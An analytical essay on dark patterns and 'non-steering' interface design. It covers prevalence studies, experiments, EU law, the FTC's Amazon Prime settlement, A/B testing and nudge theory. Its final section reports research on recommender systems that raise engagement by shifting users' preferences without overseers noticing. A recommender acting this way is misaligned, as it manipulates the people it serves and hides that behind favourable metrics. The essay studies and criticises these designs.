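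The source of a deadline helps show whether a countdown timer is steering the customer. If a courier collects parcels at five o'clock, a timer counting down to five gives customers a fact that the shop did not invent. If a sale ends at midnight, the shop chose that deadline and could have chosen next week. It probably wanted people to hurry, so the timer is a case of steering. But the shop is steering openly, as it would be with a "Last day" sign in its window, and most adults know what such signs are for.

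The truthful timer therefore looks like rather pushy persuasion in most cases. It is harder to defend when it allows much less time than the decision needs. Ten minutes may be plenty for choosing socks, but a lender who gave people ten minutes to accept a loan would be counting on them not to read the terms.

In the second case, somebody clicks "cancel" on a subscription and the company offers three more months at half price. People who are cancelling because of the price may be delighted with the offer. It gives them a true and relevant reason to stay, which makes it persuasion in the narrow sense.

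Much depends on how hard the offer is to refuse. If it appears once, beside an equally clear button that completes the cancellation, refusing it takes a few seconds. If refusing it leads to a second offer, then a list of everything the user will lose, then a survey, the company is obstructing the cancellation, even if each page would be harmless alone. No exact number of pages separates persuasion from obstruction, but a reasonable standard is that cancelling should take about as much effort as signing up did.

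Even a single polite offer of a cheaper price fails the non-steering ideal, because the user came to cancel and the company tried to change that goal. A designer who held strictly to the ideal would process the cancellation and perhaps mention the cheaper price on a page that users could consult. The ideal therefore rules out much ordinary salesmanship that few people would call a dark pattern.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with a general ban on online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas an existing European ban with similar wording applies only to online platforms. The proposal also lists designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness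 Act*, reports that there are ten, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Customers would also be able to cancel online in a few clicks.

The blacklist covers the easy cases. A timer that shows a real deadline would presumably fall under the general ban, if the proposal covered it at all, and a court would have to decide whether it was likely to manipulate anyone. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

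In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to add new designs to the list. They object that this power covers only the digital part of a longer blacklist, so the Commission could not respond in the same way to a new trick in a physical shop.

### How common dark patterns are

*Dark Patterns at Scale* was the first attempt to count dark patterns across a large part of the web. Mathur and his colleagues used software to pick out the English-language shops from a list of 361,102 popular websites. They then wrote a program that looked for products, chose a size or colour, put items in the basket and went to the checkout without paying. The program collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops.

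The program broke the pages into about 13 million pieces of text. After removing duplicates, the researchers used software to group similar pieces into 10,277 clusters, which they then read through for anything suspicious. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11.1% of the shops. More popular sites were more likely to have them.

Nearly three quarters of these were messages of three kinds: 632 warnings of low stock, 393 countdown timers and 313 notices about what other customers were doing, such as "35 people added this item to cart". The rest included 169 cases of shaming wording, 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel, 7 cases of shops slipping extra items into the basket and 5 of hidden costs. The 11% figure therefore mostly measures how many shops put pressure on customers in writing.

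The program revisited some of the sites every four hours for five days to find out which messages were false. Of the 393 timers, 157 were deceptive, because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the timer ran out. Some sites used a random number generator to produce the number of people supposedly looking at a product. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with notices about other customers' activity. One had a page called "Fake it till you make it", which explained how to create fake orders.

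The program missed a lot. It read only text, so it could overlook a decline button in pale grey on white. It skipped home pages and the pages for creating an account. In a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from only 66. It never bought anything, so it could not try to cancel a subscription, and it found those 31 cases only because the sites mentioned the difficulty in writing. Nagging would also be hard to find this way, since it may take weeks to appear. Mathur and his colleagues call their result a lower bound. That seems right for dark patterns as a whole, though anyone who thinks truthful timers are acceptable would subtract some of the 393.

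Regulators have since found much higher rates through sweeps, in which officials inspect sites themselves. EUbusiness' *40 pct of online shops engaged in manipulative practices* reports on a European sweep that looked for three kinds of dark pattern, including fake countdown timers. In early 2024, consumer authorities from 26 countries examined websites and apps that sold subscriptions, and the US Federal Trade Commission announced the results (FTC, 2024). GALA's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada Uncovers Dark Patterns on Majority of Websites* describes a sweep that privacy authorities ran alongside it.

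| Source | What it covers | Share with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | Text on 11,286 shopping sites | 11% |
| EUbusiness | 399 online shops, three kinds of dark pattern | 37% |
| FTC | 642 sites and apps selling subscriptions | Nearly 76% |
| GALA | Over 1,000 sites and apps, privacy choices | 97% |

These figures don't show that dark patterns became nine times as common. The officials could see colours and layouts, they looked at different kinds of site, and some of them used broad definitions. The FTC refers to "possible" dark patterns and notes that the review did not report whether any were illegal. A definition that covers 97% of websites may be accurate, but it does little to help a regulator decide where to start.

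The newest sweep is more useful here because it reports each practice separately. According to the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), authorities from 25 countries checked 314 online traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. Of these traders, 36% tried to add optional items to the customer's basket, and 40% of that group, or about one in seven of all traders checked, did so without clearly asking. Another 10% added fees late in the purchase.

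The authorities also found that 18% of the traders used countdown timers, claims of low stock or similar pressure, and judged more than half of these cases misleading. They evidently did not consider a timer misleading in itself. The results come from the busiest sales of the year, so they may be worse than at other times.

### How well they work

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz of the University of Chicago ran the best-known experiments on whether dark patterns change what people do. They recruited nearly 2,000 American adults for what appeared to be an online privacy survey. At the end, they told participants that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. The plan did not exist. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the screens for declining it.

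The control group saw two plain buttons, one to accept and one to decline. The group with mild dark patterns saw an accept button marked as recommended and another button marked "Other options". Those who chose the second had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added several pages about the dangers of identity theft, each with a forced wait, and a confusingly worded final question.

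In the control group, which saw two plain buttons, 11.3% of people accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% of those shown mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those shown aggressive ones. The aggressive screens therefore led about 31 in every hundred people to accept a plan they would have declined with the plain buttons. Raising the price made little difference.

The aggressive version also made people angry and led more of them to abandon the survey. The mild version did neither, but it more than doubled the acceptance rate. A company that wants its customers to come back would therefore do better with mild dark patterns. Less educated participants were more likely than better educated ones to give in to the mild version.

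Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual patterns in a second experiment with about 3,800 people. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective. The most common patterns in the 2019 crawl were different ones, such as low-stock warnings. This may be because a crawler finds written warnings easily, or because shops can buy ready-made ones, so the mismatch doesn't prove that shops are choosing badly.

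This is much stronger evidence than most studies of persuasive technology offer, but it has limits. People who take online surveys want to finish them, so an obstacle may work better on them than on someone spending an evening choosing a holiday. The experiments also measured a single decision, so we don't know how many people would have noticed the charge on their bank statement a few months later and cancelled.

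Some critics of regulation argue that consumers who care enough can and will protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues test this argument in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* The first experiment already gives it some support, since 58% of the people who faced the aggressive screens managed to refuse. But they had to go through several pages to refuse, and the people who failed were not necessarily indifferent. Because people were assigned at random, the three groups were probably about equally interested in the plan before they saw the buttons.

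### Amazon Prime

Outsiders rarely learn what a company intended, but the US government's case against Amazon brought some of the company's internal discussions into the open.

In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it signed people up for Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. According to the complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The pages reminded them of Prime's benefits and offered them cheaper plans. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

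The FTC also alleged that Amazon's managers had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because the changes would have cost the company money. When it announced the settlement in September 2025, the FTC quoted two comments from documents it had obtained before the trial: "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world", and a description of leading consumers to unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

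These comments show that some people at Amazon knew about the problem and disliked it, but they don't prove that anybody meant to deceive customers when the screens were first designed. The allegation about rejected changes is more serious. Even if a page is confusing by mistake at first, a company that learns it confuses customers, works out what a fix would cost, and leaves it alone has chosen to keep it that way.

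Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' payment details before telling them the terms of Prime. A jury was to decide the other questions. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the trial began on 22 September and that the two sides settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict. Amazon said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law", as quoted in Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025).

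Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 per person. Two executives who were also defendants paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

The order also requires Amazon to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, which it may no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping". During sign-up, Amazon must state the price, the dates of the charges and whether the membership renews automatically. Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join, without difficulty or delay. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices Identified Years Ago* (2025) points out that EPIC, an American privacy group, and its partners had drawn attention to these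 designs more than four years earlier.

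## Was non-steering a property of interfaces or a choice by designers?

Amazon's pages for joining and leaving Prime consisted of buttons, links and confirmation messages. Designers who want to help people use the same parts every day. This suggests an argument about the designers of the 1990s who meant to leave their users' goals alone:

1. The same components and psychological findings served designers who tried not to steer people and designers who tried to.
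2. Nothing in those components or findings settled whose goals they would serve.
3. What differed was the aim of the people who built the systems.

Therefore non-steering was a commitment that some designers held, and never a property of interactive systems.

If non-steering is a choice by designers, a company can copy everything visible in an interface that does not steer and still steer its users. There may be some feature that regulators could require or customers could look for if non-steering is instead a property of the interface.

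The argument is a reconstruction, since Shneiderman, Maes and Horvitz did not describe their own work this way. The second premise extends Fogg's idea of inherited intent from persuasive computers to interfaces in general. Conti and Sobiesk came closest to the third premise in *Malicious Interface Design*, where they wrote that the "key difference" between usable and malicious design is the designer's intent to put their own goals ahead of the user's. But they were classifying the websites of 2010 and had no theory about what earlier designers were doing.

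### The same parts on both sides

Writers in both traditions cited the same textbook, Shneiderman's *Designing the User Interface*. Fogg cited it when he described the computer's role as a tool, and Horvitz cited it a year later as an example of research on giving users direct control.

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, and one of Fogg's examples also both used characters. In an optional mode, LookOut's animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment and listened for an answer. If the user said "go away", it nodded and disappeared. HB, the character in Fogg's example, praised children for eating vegetables.

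In *Dark Patterns*, published in A List Apart, Brignull made the same point about psychology. He took three well-known findings and gave an honest and a deceptive use for each. Because people scan pages without reading them, a designer can put the important facts in headings or bury them in a paragraph. Because people keep defaults, the designer can preselect the option that is safest for the user or the one that earns the most. And because people copy each other, a shop can publish all its customers' reviews or only the flattering ones.

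Three findings chosen by a campaigner against dark patterns don't prove that every technique has two uses, and some finished designs clearly have only one. Brignull's article includes a form with two checkboxes about marketing messages, one worded with a double negative and the other without. Customers who ignore both boxes agree to some messages, and so do customers who tick both. It is hard to think of an honest reason for that form. But it is made of checkboxes and sentences, which honest forms also need. The first premise therefore holds for parts and findings, though not for everything built from them.

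### One formula and two sets of values

Horvitz's rule for deciding when LookOut should act shows how the same machinery can serve different people. The program estimates the probability *p* that the user has a certain goal, such as scheduling a meeting. It can act or stay idle, and the user may or may not have the goal, so there are four possible outcomes. Each gets a value between 0 and 1, which Horvitz calls its utility. The program then compares two averages:

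- value of acting = *p* × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when unwanted)
- value of staying idle = *p* × (value of idling when action is wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of idling when it is unwanted)

The program acts if acting has a higher expected value than not acting. The two values are equal when the probability that the user wants the action equals the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. The more an unwanted action would bother the user, the higher the probability must be before the program acts.

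Suppose a travel website used this rule to decide whether to add insurance to a customer's basket. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Value to the customer | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Site adds insurance, customer wants it | 1 | 1 |
| Site adds insurance, customer doesn't want it | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Site does nothing, customer wants insurance | 0.4 | 0 |
| Site does nothing, customer doesn't want insurance | 1 | 0 |

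Adding insurance the customer doesn't want makes her worse off by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and adding insurance she does want makes her better off by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold probability for adding it is therefore 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. At an estimated 20% chance that she wants insurance, adding it has an expected value of 0.36 and not adding it has an expected value of 0.88, so the site leaves her basket alone.

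With the seller's values, doing nothing is always worth 0. Adding insurance is worth at least 0.8, and slightly more if the customer wants it, since she is then less likely to complain and ask for a refund. The site therefore always adds insurance, even when the probability that she wants it is zero.

Horvitz also let the program ask the user a question before acting. If being asked is worth 0.9 to a customer who wants insurance and 0.8 to one who doesn't, a site using the customer's values would ask whenever the probability that she wants it was between about 0.29 and 0.86. To the seller, asking is worth 1 if the customer wants insurance and 0 if she doesn't, because she will say no. That is never better than adding the insurance without asking, so the seller has no reason to ask.

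Horvitz wrote that an agent should act only when it expects action to be worth more than inaction "for the user". That phrase commits the agent to serving the user, but his equations work just as well without it. He pointed out that an unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a large screen, which raises the value of acting when the user doesn't want it and so lowers the threshold for acting. A sales commission would also raise that value and lower the threshold, without benefiting the user.

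Once somebody has entered the values, they are part of the program. An inspector who read the code of two travel sites could tell which one used the seller's values, so the difference between the sites is a property of the software. Fogg therefore went too far in saying that a computer's persuasive nature does not lie in the object. The second premise is safer if it covers only the formula and other components before anyone fills in the values. Designers can build non-steering into a particular product, but somebody has to choose to do so and then leave it there, since a company could change 0.2 to 0.8 overnight without redesigning any screens.

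### Whether any design can be neutral

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges in a 2008 book, hold that no design is neutral. If they are right, it is unclear what designers could have committed themselves to by choosing not to steer users.

*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) describes a hypothetical head of food services for a city's schools who finds that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. Knowing this, she has to decide where to put the food. A random order would scatter the ingredients of a salad along the counter. She can't copy what the children would choose on their own, because their choices depend on where she puts things.

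Software designers face the same problem with defaults, since something has to happen if the user does nothing. They can sometimes avoid it by leaving every box empty and making people choose before they continue. Illinois, for example, requires drivers renewing their licences to say whether they want to be organ donors. Thaler and Sunstein report that 60% sign up, compared with 38% nationally. Other differences between Illinois and the rest of the country may explain part of the gap. Thaler and Sunstein add that people often find a required choice a nuisance and would rather have a good default. The wording of a required choice and the order of its answers may also influence some people.

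The design theorist Redström (2006) went further, arguing in *Persuasive Design* that design is inherently persuasive, and that persuasion is something designers "simply do" whether or not they choose to. In reply to Fogg's point about the rainstorm, Redström suggested that the umbrella might count as persuasive, because its designers meant to change what people do when it rains. He also described a chair that Alvar Aalto designed for tuberculosis patients, whose back encourages a posture that makes breathing easier. If Redström is right, there was never a tradition of designers who did not persuade, so the difference described in the third premise didn't exist.

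Whether he is right depends on what non-steering means. It could mean that a system does not influence its user, that its designers do not aim to change the user's goals, or only that they have no hidden or harmful aim. The grill and the energy display in the table below come from RSA's *User centred design vs. persuasive technology* (2009), written for a British charity that was studying how design changes behaviour. The author was happy for an energy display to change his habits, since he would have bought it for that purpose, but less happy about a grill that gently nudged him into becoming a vegetarian.

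| System | No influence | No aim to change the user's goals | No hidden or harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman's FilmFinder, which shows popular films at the top | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An energy display, bought by someone who wants to use less | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A grill that openly encourages its owner to give up meat | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A shop that quietly adds unwanted insurance to the basket | Fails | Fails | Fails |

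Thaler and Sunstein's objection shows that every system people use, including those in the table, influences them. But Shneiderman and Maes didn't claim to have no influence on users. People who open FilmFinder may well look at the top of the screen first and end up watching something popular, though Shneiderman had no interest in which film they picked.

Ruling out hidden or harmful aims is a sensible minimum, but it can't have distinguished the two traditions. Fogg also asked designers to avoid deception, and most of his examples were meant to do people good. The grill meets this standard as long as the box says what it does, even though its owner only wanted to cook.

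The remaining option is to define non-steering as the designer having no aim to change the user's goals. This fits what Maes, Shneiderman and Horvitz wrote, and it separates their work from a program designed to make children want vegetables. It also answers Redström. An umbrella changes what people do in the rain, but they already wanted to stay dry. Redström could still call that persuasion, since he uses the word very broadly, but the umbrella doesn't steer people towards an aim of the designer's own.

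Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, defend a similar distinction. They accept that every setting influences people, but say this doesn't excuse someone who sets out to influence them. By the same reasoning, they say, killing would be justified because everybody dies eventually. On their view, a cafeteria layout that increases cake sales is a nudge only if somebody arranged it for that purpose.

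In *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015), Sunstein still argued that nudges are inevitable and that it is "pointless to wish them away". Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reject this argument as it stands. They say that only influence is inevitable, and that this is trivially true. But they defend a narrower version of the argument, which more strongly challenges any distinction based on aims.

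Ivanković and Moles imagine a cafeteria manager called Carolyn who can predict fairly well what people will eat under any layout. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she replies that she has to choose some layout and will know the effects of whichever one she picks. After a protest, her employers dismiss her. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to arrange the food in nearly the same way. Then an equally expert manager called James arrives, sees what the layout will do, and leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between Carolyn's arranging the food and James's allowing the arrangement to continue. But they think the customer would have a fair complaint against a third manager, Naïve Bill, who knows the effect of only one layout and uses it when he could easily have avoided steering him by choosing another.

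They conclude that when a designer can reliably predict the effects of each option, it matters little whether she intended an effect or only foresaw it. This seems mostly right, and it makes the non-steering ideal more demanding, because the ideal then also applies to what a designer knowingly leaves in place. If she learns that a preselected box leads people to buy insurance they don't want, she can't excuse herself by saying that she inherited the box.

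The designer's aims still matter. Ivanković and Moles say that their argument is neutral about which layout a manager should choose, and that customers can object to what a layout promotes. Carolyn and a manager who took bribes from a cake supplier might know the same facts but use them to choose different layouts. Someone who wants to keep to the non-steering ideal can use her knowledge to pick the layout that best serves what people came for.

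That is easiest when people know what they want. Hansen and Jespersen note that people often haven't thought much about their preferences, and that their answers can depend on how a question is worded. A customer in Carolyn's cafeteria may want both a balanced diet and a dessert. Moving the fruit to the front helps with one goal and hinders the other, and Carolyn can't tell from the ideal which to favour. The ideal is a clearer guide for someone designing a calendar or a ticket machine.

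### What visibility and undo can prevent

Interface designers raise a different objection to the second premise, which is that some properties do seem to make steering harder. If every charge is visible, a shop can't hide a fee until the last page. If users can undo any action, a mistaken click does less damage. If buttons always do what their labels say, trick questions don't work. Shneiderman's principles for direct manipulation include much of this.

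On a train-booking page that follows all his principles, a ticket might cost £40. Below the price, in the same large type, is a box labelled "Travel insurance, £6", which the company has already ticked. The total of £46 appears beside it. One click removes the insurance and immediately changes the total to £40, and another click adds the insurance back.

This page steers people even though nothing on it is hidden, irreversible or unpredictable. The company ticked the box because it expects some customers who would not have ticked it themselves to leave it ticked. Thaler and Sunstein mention train and airline bookings that automatically include insurance and seat reservations as a case of organisations discovering the power of defaults. They also distinguish between helpful and self-serving defaults, though the preselected boxes look the same on the screen. Preselecting the standard software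 installation is helpful if most people would struggle with the custom one, while preselecting promotional e-mails serves the company.

Visibility still helps the customer. If she reads the page, she knows what she is paying for and can refuse in a second, which she couldn't do if the £6 appeared only on her bank statement. Experiments could show how many customers would refuse, but Luguri and Strahilevitz's can't settle this, because their mild version combined a recommended button with extra steps for people who declined.

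Visibility may not be enough. Ivanković and Moles imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how the layout of a cafeteria affects what people choose. A student named Jeff reads them for several days and thinks about his lunch. Then exams approach, and he stops noticing the posters and goes back to taking whatever is in front of him. People can only think carefully about a limited number of choices, and a customer booking a train may be saving her attention for the departure time.

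Visibility and ease of refusal are also separate. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. Steering can also be visible but hard to refuse, as when a subscriber has to telephone to cancel.

In most products, the owner also decides which of these properties users get. Conti and Sobiesk's examples of malicious design include a TiVo video recorder whose remote control lacked a button for skipping 30 seconds, and video advertisements with close buttons in colours that barely stood out. The makers could have included a skip button or a brighter close button, but they had a reason to make advertisements harder to avoid.

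A property protects users better when they control it. LookOut let users enter their own values for the four outcomes or set the thresholds directly. A travel site that did this would have to use the customer's value of 0.2 for unwanted insurance, even if the seller preferred a different one. But the seller would decide whether to offer the setting and what its default was. Many customers would never change that default, just as Thaler and Sunstein suspect that most people still have the screen saver that came with their computer.

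The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Properties such as visibility and undo rule out some methods of steering and make others less effective, so designers who want to leave users in control have good reason to insist on them. But they don't determine whose goals a system serves, because a company can provide all of them and still tick a checkbox in advance for the option it wants users to choose.

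### Markets, professional norms and law

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that designers deserve the credit. Perhaps interfaces that didn't steer people were good for business, or professional customs and the law restrained designers.

The commercial explanation is plausible for some of the systems. Microsoft sold Outlook to people who wanted to manage their mail and appointments, so it had little to gain from filling their calendars with meetings they didn't want. By 2010, Conti and Sobiesk were describing advertising as the dominant business model for thousands of websites that offered free services. Those sites had much more to gain by distracting people from what they had come to do.

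Competition also gives users only limited protection. Conti and Sobiesk proposed that users have a tolerance threshold, the point at which an interface becomes so frustrating that they give up or go to a competitor. They believed that designers of malicious interfaces aim just below it, to earn as much as possible while keeping most of their users. They asked 61 undergraduates and 47 people at two security conferences how much frustration they would accept on different kinds of website. Both groups said they would tolerate more on shopping and gaming sites than on search, news and weather sites. This suggests that a shopping site can frustrate its users more than a weather site can before they leave, but the answers were opinions from two unusual groups and don't show when people actually leave.

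Competition is weakest when people don't notice the trick. Brignull pointed out that a shop adding $100 to a $20 purchase would lose most of its customers, while one adding a few dollars would lose hardly any. Customers who don't notice have no reason to look for another shop, so an honest competitor gains nothing from them.

Professional norms had some force, though mainly after a public complaint. A member of Brignull's website accused the audiobook seller Audible of signing people up for a monthly membership when they tried to buy a single book. According to Brignull, Audible replied within days that it had reworded its offers and clarified its billing, and the offending designs disappeared. Brignull doubted that regulation would achieve much, because it had so many ways around it. The case against Amazon gives some reason to think he was too pessimistic, although the settlement came 15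 years after he started his website.

The objection doesn't show that non-steering was a property of interfaces, because markets, norms and laws are outside the interface, just as a designer's conscience is. Professional norms are also commitments, shared by many people. But the objection does weaken the third premise if that premise is about the personal virtue of particular designers. Shneiderman, Maes and Horvitz recorded their values, which probably influenced what they built. Their papers don't show whether they would have kept to those values if steering had been profitable, legal and hard to detect.

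Answering this would require examples of designers who gave up money to leave users alone. Brignull's closest example is the travel site hotels.com, which until mid-2010 showed some taxes and fees only at the end of a booking. Later that year it began to show full prices in its search results, and it went on to win several awards for customer service. He doesn't say whether its managers acted on principle or expected honesty to be profitable. He thought such changes were difficult because companies get used to the revenue from a dark pattern, and no manager wants to be the one whose improvements made profits fall overnight.

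## Steering that nobody designed: testing, ranking and the question of intent

A company can end up with a dark pattern that none of its designers proposed, just by using a rule to choose between several versions of a page. The usual method is an A/B test, in which the company shows the versions to random groups of users and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure.

### How a test can pick a confusing page

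Suppose a film-streaming company wants to lose fewer subscribers and tests three cancellation pages. Page A has a button labelled "Cancel my subscription". Page B has the same button below a long list of films the subscriber will lose access to. Page C has two buttons, "Continue" and "Back", because its designer thought short labels looked tidier. Some people who want to leave assume "Continue" means continuing to subscribe, so they press "Back".

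The company shows each page to 1,000 people who have started to cancel. A week later, it asks those who are still subscribed whether they want to be. The figures are invented.

| Page | Finish cancelling | Still subscribed | Still subscribed and happy to be | Still subscribed but want to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 (80%) | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| B | 620 (62%) | 380 | 170 | 210 |
| C | 450 (45%) | 550 | 150 | 400 |

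If a subscription costs £10 a month, page C brings in £3,500 a month more than page A from every thousand people who try to leave. A team that looks only at how many people remain subscribed will choose page C. Its members could truthfully say that they never meant to confuse anyone. They wanted people to stay, and their measure includes those who stayed only because they pressed the wrong button.

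The company has little reason to collect the figures in the last two columns, since a survey costs money and could only lead it to choose a less profitable page. If it continues to test new versions of page C and keep the winner, its pages may become steadily more confusing, because each new version only has to beat the previous one.

Testing helped dark patterns spread because psychological principles are too general to settle the details of a screen. A designer may know that deadlines make people hurry, but not whether a false countdown should start at five minutes or fifteen to make them hurry without panicking. The designer can find out by running an online experiment with a few lines of code, and large services often run dozens of experiments at once. Douglas Bowman, formerly a leading visual designer at Google, complained in 2009 that a team there was testing 41 shades because it couldn't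 decide between two blues. A team can adopt the winning shade without knowing why it won, and it can adopt a confusing button in the same way.

One remedy is to also measure what happens later. Shrinking the "Sponsored" label on an advertisement may increase clicks today but reduce users' trust in the site, so the company could also count how many people keep coming back. Google once made its advertisements harder to tell from search results, and withdrew the change after a backlash. This remedy works less well for cancellation pages, because for months the company can't tell people who are unable to find how to cancel from loyal customers.

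In 2022 Credit Karma, an American personal finance company, settled an FTC case that involved an A/B test of its credit advertising. One version told people that they were "pre-approved" and the other that their chances were "excellent". According to the law firm Venable (2022), more people clicked on "pre-approved", but lenders turned down about a third of those who applied. Finextra's *FTC fines Credit Karma $3m over false pre-approved offers* adds that applications appeared on people's credit reports and that a refusal could damage their credit scores.

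The FTC alleged that Credit Karma had learned from the test that its wording gave people false certainty. A higher click rate is weak evidence of that, because a phrase can attract clicks for many reasons. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (2022) describes stronger evidence in the FTC's complaint. Customers had complained, and the company's training materials listed questions staff might hear from "pre-approved" people whose applications had been rejected.

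### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

An A/B test usually compares a few designs made by people. A recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or articles each user sees, makes far more choices and adjusts them in response to what users do. Its engineers choose a measure, such as clicks or time spent, and the program learns what raises it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can get better at predicting clicks either by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. A news recommender might do the latter by driving away readers with varied tastes and keeping those who always click on the same kind of story.

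Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the program's score. It is hidden if the program wouldn't learn that behaviour however long it trained, and pursued if the program behaves that way. A recommender that learns only from the next click cannot connect today's recommendation with how the reader has changed a month later, so its incentive to change readers may stay hidden. They worried that a small change in the training method could reveal it.

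Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. In each round, a program could take half a point at once, or give it up and receive a whole point in the next round. Programs that learned only from the current round should always take the half point, and under ordinary training they nearly always did. The researchers then trained groups of programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the programs often came to give up the half point, although each still learned only from the current round. Programs that happened to give it up scored better, so the researchers' procedure copied them.

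A company that keeps the winner of every A/B test is doing something similar. Even if it trains its recommender only to get the next click, years of keeping whichever version performed best could produce one that shapes its users' tastes.

In a simulated news site, the same copying procedure made programs accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, so we can't learn from it how suggestible real readers are. As a remedy, they tried repeatedly moving each program to a different copy of its surroundings, so that another program received the later benefit. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

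*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. From the start, the reward was engagement over a long period. The simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so the recommender could increase engagement by moving them towards those tastes.

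The usual measure of engagement scores each item by the preferences a user has when choosing it. Carroll and colleagues also scored the same items by the preferences users started with, and by the preferences they would have developed if the site had shown them items at random. This last set was a rough stand-in for how people's tastes change naturally.

| What the recommender sought | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
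|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement now | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement over the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Seeking long-run engagement raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing things they would originally have valued at about nothing. A company that saw only the engagement figures would conclude it was serving its users better. The penalty largely prevented this change in users' choices. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a business that depends on advertising might disagree.

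Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to change people. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

### Evidence from real platforms

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some better evidence. In its 2023 experiment, 4,965 active American users of X spent about seven weeks on one of two randomly assigned feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order, and the other showed posts that X's algorithm chose and ranked.

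People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged with X, and their opinions on current issues moved in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The overall shift in political attitudes was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment found no significant effect on which party people supported or on hostility between the parties.

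Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This could also explain why an earlier experiment that replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones found no change in political attitudes. Earlier studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms trap people among like-minded content.

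So a recommender in everyday use can change what some people think and whom they choose to follow. The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm gained engagement by changing its users, as the simulated recommenders did. Conservative posts may have held people's attention, and the change in opinion may have been a by-product. The people the algorithm affected came from the quarter of participants who had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from everyone else.

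An outside experiment also can't establish whether anybody at X wanted this result. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the algorithm favoured right-wing content when the platform introduced it in 2016, under different owners, so the current owner's politics can't be the whole explanation.

### Where the intent could lie

Fogg's idea that computers inherit their intent from people doesn't fit these cases well. The streaming company intended to keep its subscribers, so Fogg could call page C persuasive technology, but nobody intended the confusion that makes it work. The feed on X is a harder case. If its engineers only wanted people to spend more time on the site, they did not intend to change anyone's opinion of the war in Ukraine. Fogg's definition would treat that change as a side effect, even if the algorithm caused it in millions of people.

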